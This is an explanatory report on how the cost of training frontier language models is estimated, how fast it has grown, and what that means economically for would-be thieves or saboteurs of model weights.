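# The cost of training frontier language models and what it puts at stake for attackers

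## What a training run costs money for, and what it produces

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Frontier models are the most capable models of the day, and few companies can afford to build one. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers. That spending produces a set of files small enough to fit on a hard drive.

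A common argument in AI security is that if model files keep getting more expensive to make and stay easy to copy, thieves will have more reason to steal them, and saboteurs will be able to do more expensive damage by interfering with training. Whether that follows depends on what the money pays for and who would have to spend it again.

### From random numbers to a finished model

The program contains a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, and these numbers are the model's weights. Developers state a model's size in parameters, which here means weights. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish.

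In pre-training, the developer feeds the network text cut into tokens (words or fragments of words). The network predicts the next token, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the network has learned grammar, facts and programming languages. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it pre-trained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, estimates that there are four tokens to every three words, so this would be roughly 25 trillion words.

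According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (GPUs, or Google's own TPUs). The useful length of a run is limited because chips and methods keep improving, so a developer who starts later can overtake one who started early on older equipment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends in AI, estimates this economic limit at about nine months.

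Pre-training yields a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a product. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for outputs that succeed. DeepSeek used both methods to train separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, instruction following and other domains, and then trained a single model to imitate all of them.

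That last step is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek distilled from its own specialist models, but a developer can also distill from a competitor's model and gain some of its capabilities without access to its weights.

All through the run the software also saves checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which an interrupted run can resume, so that a hardware failure does not send the developer back to the beginning. (Developers use the same word for the finished files they publish.)

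### Why the result is so small

A training run can keep tens of thousands of chips busy for months and produce a file of only a terabyte or two. The file is this small because training adjusts the same parameters over and over, and the file holds only their final values. Its size is the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up, so training the same network for twice as long would produce a file of the same size.

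Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, according to its model card, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The difference is presumably scaling factors and parts of the network that Moonshot stores at higher precision.

Most American frontier developers keep their parameter counts secret, so "a few terabytes" is partly a guess for their models. The paper *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, but the forum post *Or, did a chief scientist of an AI assistant startup conclusively show* contests this. Even a model that size would take up about 5 terabytes at half a byte per parameter, though at two bytes it would need about 19.

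Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer, Moonshot, has published the weights for anyone to download. The term implies fewer permissions than "open source". Willison points out that K3's licence requires larger companies that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially. Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, but its availability affects whether a closed model is worth stealing.

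### What the developer pays for

An account of training costs starts with computation, which is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Developers disclose the total only roughly, if at all. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers reveal about pre-training, uses a standard that requires one significant figure, so "5 × 10^25 FLOP" is precise enough.

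A FLOP count becomes a bill only when one knows how fast the chips really worked. Manufacturers quote a peak speed, and no training run reaches it, because chips wait for data and for each other. Utilisation (often written MFU) is the share of the peak that a run achieves. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% for pre-training on the chips they consider, and less for reinforcement learning, in which the chips spend much of their time generating text. They convert computation into dollars like this:

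cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Halving utilisation doubles the cost of the same computation. Utilisation depends partly on the model's design. Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. DeepSeek's larger model, for example, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. In the training runs of *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), mean utilisation fell from 35.7% with a single expert to 22.0% with 32, and the 32-expert models typically needed 1.69 times as many chip-hours as their single-expert counterparts. Those runs used about 5,900 chip-hours in total, a tiny fraction of what a frontier run uses, so the exact percentages may not carry over to large clusters.

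*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the chips' average share of hardware and energy costs at 44%. The rest of the servers accounts for 29%, the network that links the servers for 17%, and energy for about 9%. Pay for researchers and engineers is an additional cost. For the four models whose development the paper examines in detail, staff pay, including company shares, made up between 29 and 49% of the total cost.

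These estimates exclude the cost of data and buildings. Developers scrape much of their text from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, as RAND notes, but sorting and labelling it takes a great deal of human work. Serving the finished model to customers is also a separate expense, which Epoch AI lists apart from research in its breakdown of company spending.

Developers also pay for experiments. A final training run is all the pre-training and post-training that produces one released model. Research compute is all the computing a developer pays for to develop models, including final training runs, smaller trial runs, synthetic data and models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. They estimate the share at about 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, both smaller Chinese companies,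 over roughly the following year.

Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of its final run, while the newer shares imply a multiple of 4 to 10. The comparison is loose because the newer figures measure dollars rather than computation and cover all of a company's research in a year. Still, quoting the cost of a final run as "the cost of the model" probably leaves out most of the cost.

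### One cluster, three prices

Even for the final run alone, there are three usual ways of stating the cost, and their results differ by large factors. To see why, suppose a developer buys 20,000 new chips at $40,000 each, including each chip's share of servers and networking, and trains one model on them for 90 days. The run uses 43.2 million chip-hours. If each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and the run achieves 35% utilisation, it performs about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

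Amortised cost counts only the part of the hardware's value that the run uses up, plus energy. Cottier and colleagues base the loss of value on the pace at which newer chips offer more computing per dollar, which takes about 28% off a chip's value in a year. For a single run they use an approximation:

hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the continuous yearly rate at which a chip loses value, which leaves it worth about 28% less after a year. For the invented cluster, this gives $64 million, and electricity at ten cents per chip-hour adds $4 million.

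| Way of stating the cost | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised | hardware value used up in 90 days, plus energy | about $68 million |
| Cloud-rental | 43.2 million chip-hours at $3 | about $130 million |
| Full purchase | 20,000 chips at $40,000 | $800 million |

All three figures describe the same run. Cloud-rental cost is higher than amortised cost because the rental price also covers the provider's buildings, staff, idle chips and profit. Cottier and colleagues find it about twice as high on average, and expect it to overstate what frontier developers pay, since they mostly own their hardware or rent it under private agreements. The purchase price is far higher still because the cluster remains usable after the run. After 90 days, the developer still has hardware worth about $740 million and can train something else on it.

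The right number depends on the purpose. For someone who already owns a cluster, training one more model on it costs roughly the amortised figure. Anyone without a cluster must either find a provider willing to rent out 20,000 chips or raise the full $800 million. If the developer had started the same run on the same chips a year later, the amortised cost would have been closer to $50 million. Estimates for real models differ for these reasons, and headlines about training costs seldom specify the method.

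### The argument about attackers

With these terms in place, the argument about theft has four steps:

1. The cost of training a frontier model is rising.
2. The weights embody that cost. Whoever holds them, knows the model's architecture and has enough chips can run the model.
3. Copying the weights costs next to nothing compared with producing them.
4. So the motive to steal them rises as training gets more expensive.

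In a report on securing weights against theft, RAND argues that weights "uniquely represent the culmination" of the computing, data and algorithmic work that went into training. An attacker would need all of those inputs to reproduce the weights, but one who had stolen them would need only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model. Many employees know the architecture, and an attacker may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

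The third step concerns only the price of making a copy once someone has access, and getting access may be very hard. RAND treats the size of frontier models as a help to the defender, since terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice and stop than a few pages of source code.

People also claim that the more a run costs, the more an attacker can destroy by halting or corrupting it. RAND leaves this outside its scope, though it names the integrity and availability of models as separate concerns. In the invented cluster, each idle day would waste about $750,000 at amortised cost, or $1.4 million at rental prices. Checkpoints limit the damage from an interruption, because the developer loses only the work since the last save. Corruption that goes unnoticed for weeks could be worse, because it may have spoiled the checkpoints too.

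Both versions of the argument mix up sums that belong to different people. One is the developer's past spending, which in the example is $68 million for the final run and perhaps several times that for earlier research. That money is already spent, whether or not anyone steals the result.

A theft would save the thief whatever they would have to pay today to get an equally capable model by other means, regardless of what the developer spent. This replacement cost could be far below the developer's spending if an open-weight model is good enough or distillation gets close. A competitor who has learned from others which ideas work can also skip much of the experimentation, as Denain and Wu point out, and so could in principle replicate the result for a fraction of the original cost. But for an actor who cannot obtain 20,000 chips at any price, the replacement cost could be far higher than what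 the developer spent.

The developer's loss differs from the attacker's gain. After a theft, the developer still has its weights and can keep selling access to the model, so it loses whatever revenue or technical lead the copy takes away. After sabotage, the attacker has gained no model, but the developer has lost chip time and is perhaps several weeks behind its competitors.

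## Cost estimates built from hardware and computing data

Developers rarely publish what a model cost, so most figures are estimates by outsiders, who work out how many chips the developer used and for how long, then put a price on each chip-hour. Cottier and colleagues have probably made the most thorough public attempt. They started from Epoch AI's database of 796 notable models and kept the 276 that had an estimate of training computation and came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Of these, they selected the 41 that ranked among the ten largest by computation when released. They also collected 142 purchase and rental price quotes for 24 kinds of chip. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier version of the study, which covered up to 45 models.

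### From the price of a chip to the cost of a run

Nvidia's A100, a common training chip of that period, sold for about $15,000 in 2020. Each chip has to be installed in a server with ordinary processors, memory and links to other chips. Cottier and colleagues compared the prices of complete Nvidia servers with the prices of the chips inside them and found that the server multiplies the cost of an A100 by 1.66. The network between servers makes up 19% of the whole cluster's cost, which multiplies the total by a further 1.23. This brings the hardware cost to about $30,600 per chip.

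The chips also lose value as they age. If a run starts two years after the A100 reached buyers, depreciation at 28% a year leaves each chip's share of the cluster worth about $16,100, and each hour of training uses up 59 cents of that. Multiplying this hourly figure by the number of chip-hours gives the hardware cost of the run. Some developers disclose the number of chips and the length of the run, which together give the chip-hours. For the others, Cottier and colleagues divide the total computation by the speed each chip probably achieved.

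The last item, energy, is estimated by multiplying the hardware's rated power by the fraction drawn in practice (75% for GPUs, 43% for Google's TPUs), an allowance for cooling and power distribution, and the year's industrial electricity price. The resulting cost is small. Epoch AI's more recent inputs for xAI's Grok 4 imply about 1.3 kilowatt-hours for each hour on an H100, the A100's successor, or about ten cents at eight cents per kilowatt-hour.

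This method puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. Buying GPT-4's cluster outright would have cost about $800 million, twenty times the amortised figure.

The depreciation rule is open to doubt. Under it, a six-year-old A100 loses less than 20 cents of value per hour. Yet *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), a paper on AI benchmarks with an appendix on training costs, prices an hour on an A100 at $1.50, and the technical report *EngGPT2* (2026) prices it at €2. Electricity, buildings and the provider's profit explain part of the gap, but old chips also seem to have kept more of their earning power than the rule implies. The depreciation rate has a limited effect on the cost estimates, because a chip that loses value faster is also worth less when the run begins. When Cottier and colleagues more than doubled the rate, their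 estimates rose by only 30% on average.

### Where $78 million and $191 million come from

The cloud-rental method estimates cost by multiplying chip-hours by a rental price. Cottier and colleagues matched each developer with its most likely cloud provider (Microsoft for OpenAI, Google Cloud for Google's own labs) and used the price nearest to the date when the developer would have signed up. They applied the rate for a three-year commitment even to short training runs, because providers often quoted them prices well below the public list prices.

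The best-known cost figures in AI come from this second method. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, Stanford HAI, publishes an annual statistical survey of AI called the AI Index. The 2024 edition, which ZDNET quoted in *Gen AI training costs soar yet risks are poorly measured*, put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and Gemini Ultra at $191 million. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives $79 million and $192 million, presumably because of inflation adjustment. The estimates came from Epoch AI and are the same cloud-rental figures as in the study by Cottier and colleagues. They cover what the chip-hours for the final training run would have cost at a rental price and exclude staff and experiments, although people often repeat them as what OpenAI and Google spent.

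Gemini Ultra cost less to train than GPT-4 by the amortised method but more than twice as much by the rental method. The two methods disagree because Google trained it on TPUs, which it does not sell, so they have no public purchase price. For the amortised method, Cottier and colleagues estimated what a TPU costs to manufacture (about $2,200 for the fourth version) and what a GPU of equal performance would have sold for (about $12,100), then took the geometric mean, roughly $5,200. The rental method uses the price Google charges outside customers, which includes its margin.

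Both figures may be about right, but they measure different costs. The $30 million is closer to what Google spent on the run, while the $192 million is closer to what an outsider would have paid to repeat it, if Google had agreed to rent out that many chips and the outsider already knew how to train the model. The $192 million figure is therefore more useful for estimating what a thief saves.

Rental estimates also depend heavily on the hourly price used. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is a good test because Meta disclosed more than most developers. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and rates this estimate as high-precision. Meta reported a utilisation of 38 to 43% on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). These figures imply 25 to 28 million chip-hours. Stanford HAI gives a training cost of $170 million, or $6 to $7 per chip-hour. When pricing a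 2024 run, Epoch AI describes $2 per chip-hour as the general industry level, and at that price the same hours cost $50 to $56 million. Epoch AI's amortised estimate for the model is $50 million. Most of the difference between $170 million and $50 million seems to come from the choice of hourly price.

### Adding people and experiments

Cottier and colleagues applied their most complete method to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. The method covers all the computation used in development and the pay of researchers and engineers.

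To account for experiments, the estimates multiply the computation of the final run by a factor with a median of 2.2. The evidence for this factor is limited but consistent. The smaller versions of GPT-3 alone add at least 14% to the computation of its main run. The makers of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used about 63% of their computation on smaller models, and OPT's developers estimated their total computation at roughly twice that of the largest run. For GPT-4, including experiments raises the amortised hardware cost to $90 million.

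Staff are harder to count than chips. The study used developers' published lists of contributors (25 people for GPT-3, 284 for GPT-4, 941 for Gemini) and assumed that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their working time on the model. It estimated pay from websites that collect salary reports, with a median of $330,000 a year including shares and overheads. For the 428 people whom Google listed only as "contributors" to Gemini, it assumed a median of 1% of full-time work, which Cottier and colleagues think may still be too high.

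In the 2024 summary, hardware accounts for 47 to 67% of the total development cost of these four models, staff for 29 to 49%, and energy for 2 to 6%. A later version of the paper lowers the upper end for hardware to 64%. Without equity, the staff share falls to 19 to 33%. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, at 49%, partly because its chips cost Google so little.

The paper's text does not give a total dollar cost for each model, but its cost shares allow rough estimates. If $90 million of hardware is 47 to 64% of GPT-4's cost, the total is $140 to $190 million. For Gemini Ultra, 2.2 times $30 million is $66 million, and if that is the half not spent on staff, the total is about $130 million.

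| What the figure covers | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortised hardware and energy | $40 million | $30 million |
| Final run, cloud rental | $79 million | $192 million |
| Whole development, with staff (derived from the shares) | about $140–190 million | about $130 million |

All of these estimates are imprecise. For their amortised estimates, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the central value for models trained on GPUs, and 0.2 to 5 times for those trained on TPUs. The range for GPT-4, estimated at $40 million, is therefore $12 million to $160 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the price of the chips and the number of chip-hours.

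They could check their results against developers' accounts in only two cases. OPT's logbook records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million, while their estimates were $1.5 million by rental price and $0.7 million by amortisation. For BLOOM, a public grant and the final run's share of the project's energy use suggest a cost of about $1.2 million, against estimates of $2 million and $0.8 million. The amortised estimate was too low both times. Two small models from 2022 are weak evidence, but they give some reason to suspect that the headline $40 million is also too low.

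### Grok 4, worked through

For newer models there is usually less information, and the calculation shrinks to the short formula that Denain and Wu use to turn FLOP into dollars. Grok 4 is the natural example, since Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An H100 has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, according to Stanford HAI. With 35% utilisation and $2 an hour:

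chip-hours = 5 × 10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 400 million

cost = 400 million × $2 ≈ $0.8 billion

Neither of the last two inputs is certain. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how it fills gaps in its database, gives 30 to 50% as typical utilisation for large runs, and Llama 3.1 falls within that range. Other runs do worse. The developers of *EngGPT2* measured 21% in pre-training and only 14% when they trained the model on long documents. An outsider who knew their total computation and assumed 40% would have guessed about half the chip-hours that they really used in pre-training. On price, Epoch AI uses $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Here is Grok 4 across those ranges:

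| Utilisation | Chip-hours | At $1.50 | At $2 | At $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 702 million | $1.05 billion | $1.40 billion | $2.11 billion |
| 35% | 401 million | $0.60 billion | $0.80 billion | $1.20 billion |
| 50% | 281 million | $0.42 billion | $0.56 billion | $0.84 billion |

The highest figure is five times the lowest, and this takes the amount of computation as given.

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is near the bottom of the table. It assumes 246 million H100-hours and reaches $490 million by two methods, one using rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour and the other using depreciation plus electricity. The agreement is a little surprising because the rental method came out twice as high in the study by Cottier and colleagues. Cheaper rental is a likely explanation, since prices in the older comparison could be much higher, as the $6 or $7 an hour implied for Llama shows.

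The chip-hour figure is the weaker part of the estimate. To perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 246 million chip-hours, the chips would have needed to run at 57% of their peak, which is above Epoch's typical range. xAI may have done some of the work with less precise numbers, which chips process faster, or the estimate of either FLOP or chip-hours may be off. Epoch says both depend largely on public statements by xAI that are "often vague". The narrow price range also makes the cost estimate look more certain than it is.

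Estimates of the run's carbon emissions also illustrate the uncertainty. Epoch AI puts them at about 150,000 tons, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 72,816 tons. Emissions depend on chip-hours, power use and the source of the electricity, so the two organisations' assumptions about these must together differ by a factor of about two.

### Closed models with and without estimates

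The formula requires a FLOP count, which Epoch AI can estimate in three ways. When it knows the model's size and the amount of training text, it multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens and by about six. For a mixture-of-experts model, it counts only the active parameters. DeepSeek's larger V4 model, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, took about 10^25 FLOP to pre-train. On H100s at 35% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, this would cost around $16 million, though DeepSeek may well have used other chips and paid other prices.

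When a developer has disclosed its hardware and training time, Epoch AI multiplies them to estimate the computation used. For many closed models it lacks this information, so it infers the computation from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating scores to computation for models whose computation is known, then uses the curve to estimate the new model's computation from its scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known values, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average and about five in the worst cases. It does not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because they also use extra computation when they answer.

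The dollar column in this table applies the same assumptions as before, 35% utilization and $2 per H100-hour, to Epoch's compute estimates. The figures are useful for comparing the sizes of training runs but should not be read as what any developer actually spent.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Basis of the estimate | Cost by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | benchmark scores | about $60 million |
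| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | benchmark scores | about $60 million |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | benchmark scores | about $100 million |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | comparison with other models | about $240 million |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | hardware and company statements | about $740 million |

These estimates exclude Claude 3.7 Sonnet because Epoch derived its computation figure from a remark by Anthropic about the model's cost. Converting that figure back into dollars would be circular. Mistral Large has the same problem, because Epoch calculated its figure from a known training cost and a provider's hourly rate.

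The table's figure for GPT-4.5 is almost certainly too low. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI set aside the benchmark estimate and used the training cluster, about which it had better information. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The low end of both ranges gives 86 million chip-hours, or over 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilisation. Middling values give about 185 million chip-hours and a cost of nearly $400 million, four times the table's figure. The cost is $130 million if every input is set to its low value and $1.2 billion if every input is set to its high value. Estimates for models without evidence like the satellite images of GPT-4.5's cluster deserve little confidence, given how inaccurate the benchmark estimate appears to be here.

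There are hardly any cost estimates for the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's table of training costs ends with Grok 4, from July 2025, at a rounded $500 million. The entries just before it are Grok-2 at $30 million and Llama 3.1-405B at $50 million, both from the summer of 2024. The table contains no OpenAI model after GPT-4 and no Anthropic model at all. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost from the same database. Its latest observation, from July 2026, still puts the record at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, which is consistent with the estimate for Grok 4.

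Developers may have trained more expensive models since, as the cost table leaves out some recent ones. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* included tests of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but neither has an entry in the table. The 2025 AI Index had a section on training costs, but the table of contents for the corresponding 2026 chapter lists none. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Among 2026 models, outsiders can therefore best estimate the costs of open-weight ones like DeepSeek's.

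### What the estimates leave out

Missing hardware details are the most obvious problem with these estimates. Epoch AI sorts the entries in its database by confidence. A "confident" entry may be off by a factor of 3, a "likely" one by 10 and a "speculative" one by 31. Its example of a speculative entry is GPT-4, the model whose cost people quote most often. Epoch estimated GPT-4's computation from second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run.

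Estimates based on public prices also miss private discounts. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses Amazon's public list price of $14.21 for an hour on Nvidia's B200, a newer and faster chip than the H100 that does more computation per hour. A company that rents tens of thousands of chips for years is unlikely to pay the list price, so an estimate based on it will probably be too high.

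Reinforcement learning pushes the error the other way, because chips generate text slowly. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and its arithmetic units are idle for much of the time. In the main reinforcement-learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project that adapted two small models to Cantonese, generating text took 81% of the time for one model and 87% for the other. The larger model's attempts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the limit of 16,384, and the rest of the system had to wait for them. Reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for all the other training. The project started from existing models, so these totals don't include pre-training from scratch, and the proportions at a frontier developer will be different.

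If half of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the other half ran at 35%, the run would need about 900 million H100-hours. At $2 per H100-hour, it would cost about $1.8 billion, more than double the earlier result for the same amount of computation. Nobody outside the companies knows the real split. A formula with a single utilisation figure for the whole run becomes less reliable as developers put more of their computation into reinforcement learning.

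These estimates also omit failed runs. In the Cantonese project, abandoned attempts added 775 GPU-hours to the reinforcement-learning stage, making it 46% more expensive. Frontier developers' failed runs seldom become public, and an estimate that starts from the released model cannot include them.

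## How fast costs have grown, and how the forecasts turned out

Cost estimates for single models can be wrong by a factor of three or more, but a growth rate across many models is more reliable. If every estimate assumes too low a price for servers, the whole trend shifts down but the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate is wrong when the errors change over time, or when the early models in a sample are of a different kind from the later ones.

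### Two fitted trends

Researchers usually plot the logarithm of each model's cost against its release date and fit a straight line. This assumes that cost multiplies by the same factor every year:

log10(cost) = a + b × year

growth per year = 10^b

doubling time in months = 12 × log10(2) ÷ b

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) covers 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. Training costs grew with a slope b of 0.49 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, with a 90% interval of 0.37 to 0.56, so they roughly tripled every year.

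That sample includes notable systems of every size. The fitted line rises from about two cents in 2009 to about $80,000 in 2022, while the most expensive run in the sample, Google's mathematics model Minerva, cost an estimated $3.3 million. So the tripling mostly reflects ordinary AI research moving beyond experiments run on desktop computers. For 25 unusually large systems published from October 2015 onwards, costs grew by a factor of only 1.6 a year (a slope of 0.2 orders of magnitude), with an interval from about 1.3 to 2.5.

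Cottier and colleagues looked only at frontier models. Across the 41 in their sample, the amortised cost of the final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016. Their 2024 summary gives a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1 for this rate, and the later version of the paper gives a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Most of the difference comes from the confidence level, because at 95% the later interval would run from about 1.9 to 3.0.

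Growth of 2.4 times a year means that costs double every 9.5 months. However, the heading directly above the 2.4 figure in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes costs as "doubling every eight months", which would be growth of 2.8 times a year. That rate is inside the interval, but over five years it would multiply costs by about 180, compared with 80 at 2.4 times a year.

### How much the slope depends on the sample

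Cottier and colleagues repeated the fit with the top three, five and twenty models by computation instead of the top ten, and the slope stayed similar. The slope was flatter when they selected models by how far they were above the long-run trend in computation, which excluded many earlier models.

The 2023 study used a similar rule for its large systems, which helps explain the low slope of 0.2. DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were so expensive for 2017 that they made later outliers look less extreme. The study, written for Epoch AI, acknowledged that the cost of large systems could not keep growing more slowly than the average for long, because the average would soon overtake it.

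The growth estimate depends more on how Google's TPU chips are treated than on the choice between three models and twenty. When Cottier and colleagues removed every model trained on TPUs, 22 remained, and the growth rate rose to about 3 times a year. Release date then explained 77% of the variation in log cost, up from 58%. They estimated that a TPU cost about $5,000 in every generation, although the fourth performs more than five times as well as the first. Nvidia's prices rose over the same years, from $5,000 for a K80 in 2014 to $15,000 for an A100 in 2020. Google's later models therefore look cheap for their size, which probably lowers the combined growth rate. If Google's real costs per chip also rose, the combined estimate of 2.4 times a year is too low.

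Other changes to the calculation had little effect on the growth rate. Costs based on rental prices grew by a factor of 2.5 a year across 36 models, and costs based on the purchase price of the hardware grew at the same rate across 40 estimates. Different depreciation rates raised or lowered the cost estimates without significantly changing how fast they grew. For frontier models since 2016, the defensible range is growth by a factor of about 2.4 to 3 a year, before allowing for statistical error.

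### Why computation grows faster than cost

Developers have increased the computation in their largest runs faster than the bill for it, because a dollar buys more computing each year:

growth in cost = growth in computation ÷ growth in computation per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Its longer-run estimate for notable models more broadly is around fourfold a year. Improvements in hardware price-performance offset part of the effect on cost. Cottier and colleagues use a gain of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 1.38, which doubles the computing a dollar buys in a little over two years.

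*The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports an estimate by Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, that the cost of training roughly triples each year. He divided the annual growth in computation, 4 times, by the annual gain in efficiency, 1.3 times. His estimate is noticeably higher than the fitted growth rate of 2.4 times a year.

The gap may come from the way chips handle numbers. The 1.38 figure measures arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, but developers have moved to shorter ones, which chips process faster. Epoch AI credits this change with an eightfold improvement. If that took about ten years, it adds a factor of 1.23 a year, and the sum becomes:

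4 ÷ (1.38 × 1.23) ≈ 2.4

The periods and samples differ too much to justify so close a match. If computation grows 5 times a year, the same division gives 2.9. The saving is also limited, because a developer who has gone from 32 bits to 8 can halve the length of its numbers only a few more times. After that, growth in computation will raise costs more directly.

### The record, run by run

A fitted line smooths over what happened at the very top. These are the successive cost records in Epoch AI's table of training costs, in 2023 dollars and including systems that play games:

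| Model | Released | Estimated cost | Multiple of previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (Google's translation system) | September 2016 | $200,000 | – |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | $600,000 | 3 |
| OpenAI Five (plays a video game) | December 2019 | $4 million | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | $5 million | 1.25 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | 8 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | $50 million | 1.25 |
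| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $500 million | 10 |

From GNMT to Grok 4, the record training cost rose 2,500-fold in 8.8 years, which again comes to 2.4 times a year. But most of the recent growth came in two jumps, and the record barely rose in the years around them. The jump to GPT-4 looks more abrupt than it was because the table uses release dates. According to Cottier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released GPT-3.5.

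The growth rate depends heavily on the dates used, because there are so few steps. Poleg reports a tenfold rise since GPT-4, which is growth of 2 times a year over the 3.3 years to his latest observation, in July 2026. But the record holder, Grok 4, came out on 9 July 2025. It cost 12.5 times as much as GPT-4 and came out 2.3 years later, which is growth of about 3 times a year.

Even the corrected rate is uncertain, because it is based on only two models. The 90% range for GPT-4's cost, $12 million to $160 million, alone allows a rate anywhere from 1.6 to 5 times a year. Starting from GPT-3, at $2 million in May 2020, gives a rate of 2.9 times a year, which is consistent with computation growing 5 times a year.

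No later model in the table has a higher estimated cost than Grok 4. If costs had kept growing 2.4 times a year from Grok 4, the most expensive model released by late November 2026 would have cost about $1.7 billion. Such a model may exist, since the table includes few recent closed models, but it has no public cost estimate.

### What forecasters expected

Cottier and colleagues extended the trend from GPT-4's $40 million and projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion at the start of 2027. That date is now weeks away, and the highest estimate so far is half that amount. Grok 4's estimated cost was still above the trend when it came out in July 2025, since the same extrapolation gave only about $300 million for that month.

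Whether the forecast has come true also depends on how costs are calculated. Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion threshold has not been reached, but some plausible assumptions about utilisation and price put Grok 4's training run above it. Cottier and colleagues had warned that their absolute figures might be too low and that the threshold might be reached early.

An older forecast, from Epoch AI's 2023 study, did better than one might expect. In January 2023, the most expensive run on record had cost about $3 million, and the trend fitted to large systems implied that such a system would cost only $80 million at the start of 2030. The study also corrected for likely bias in the estimates and used some intuition to forecast that the most expensive run of 2025 would cost $380 million, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion. Grok 4's cost was close to the middle of that forecast.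 The interval was so wide that it was fairly likely to contain the actual cost, but the central figure required a hundredfold rise in about two years.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had better access to developers' plans, but his forecasts were less accurate. In August 2023 he suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model" (quoted in Meyer). In July 2024 he put the cost of some models then in training at "more like a billion" dollars, according to *How Much Does It Cost to Develop and Train AI?* (Shibu, 2024).

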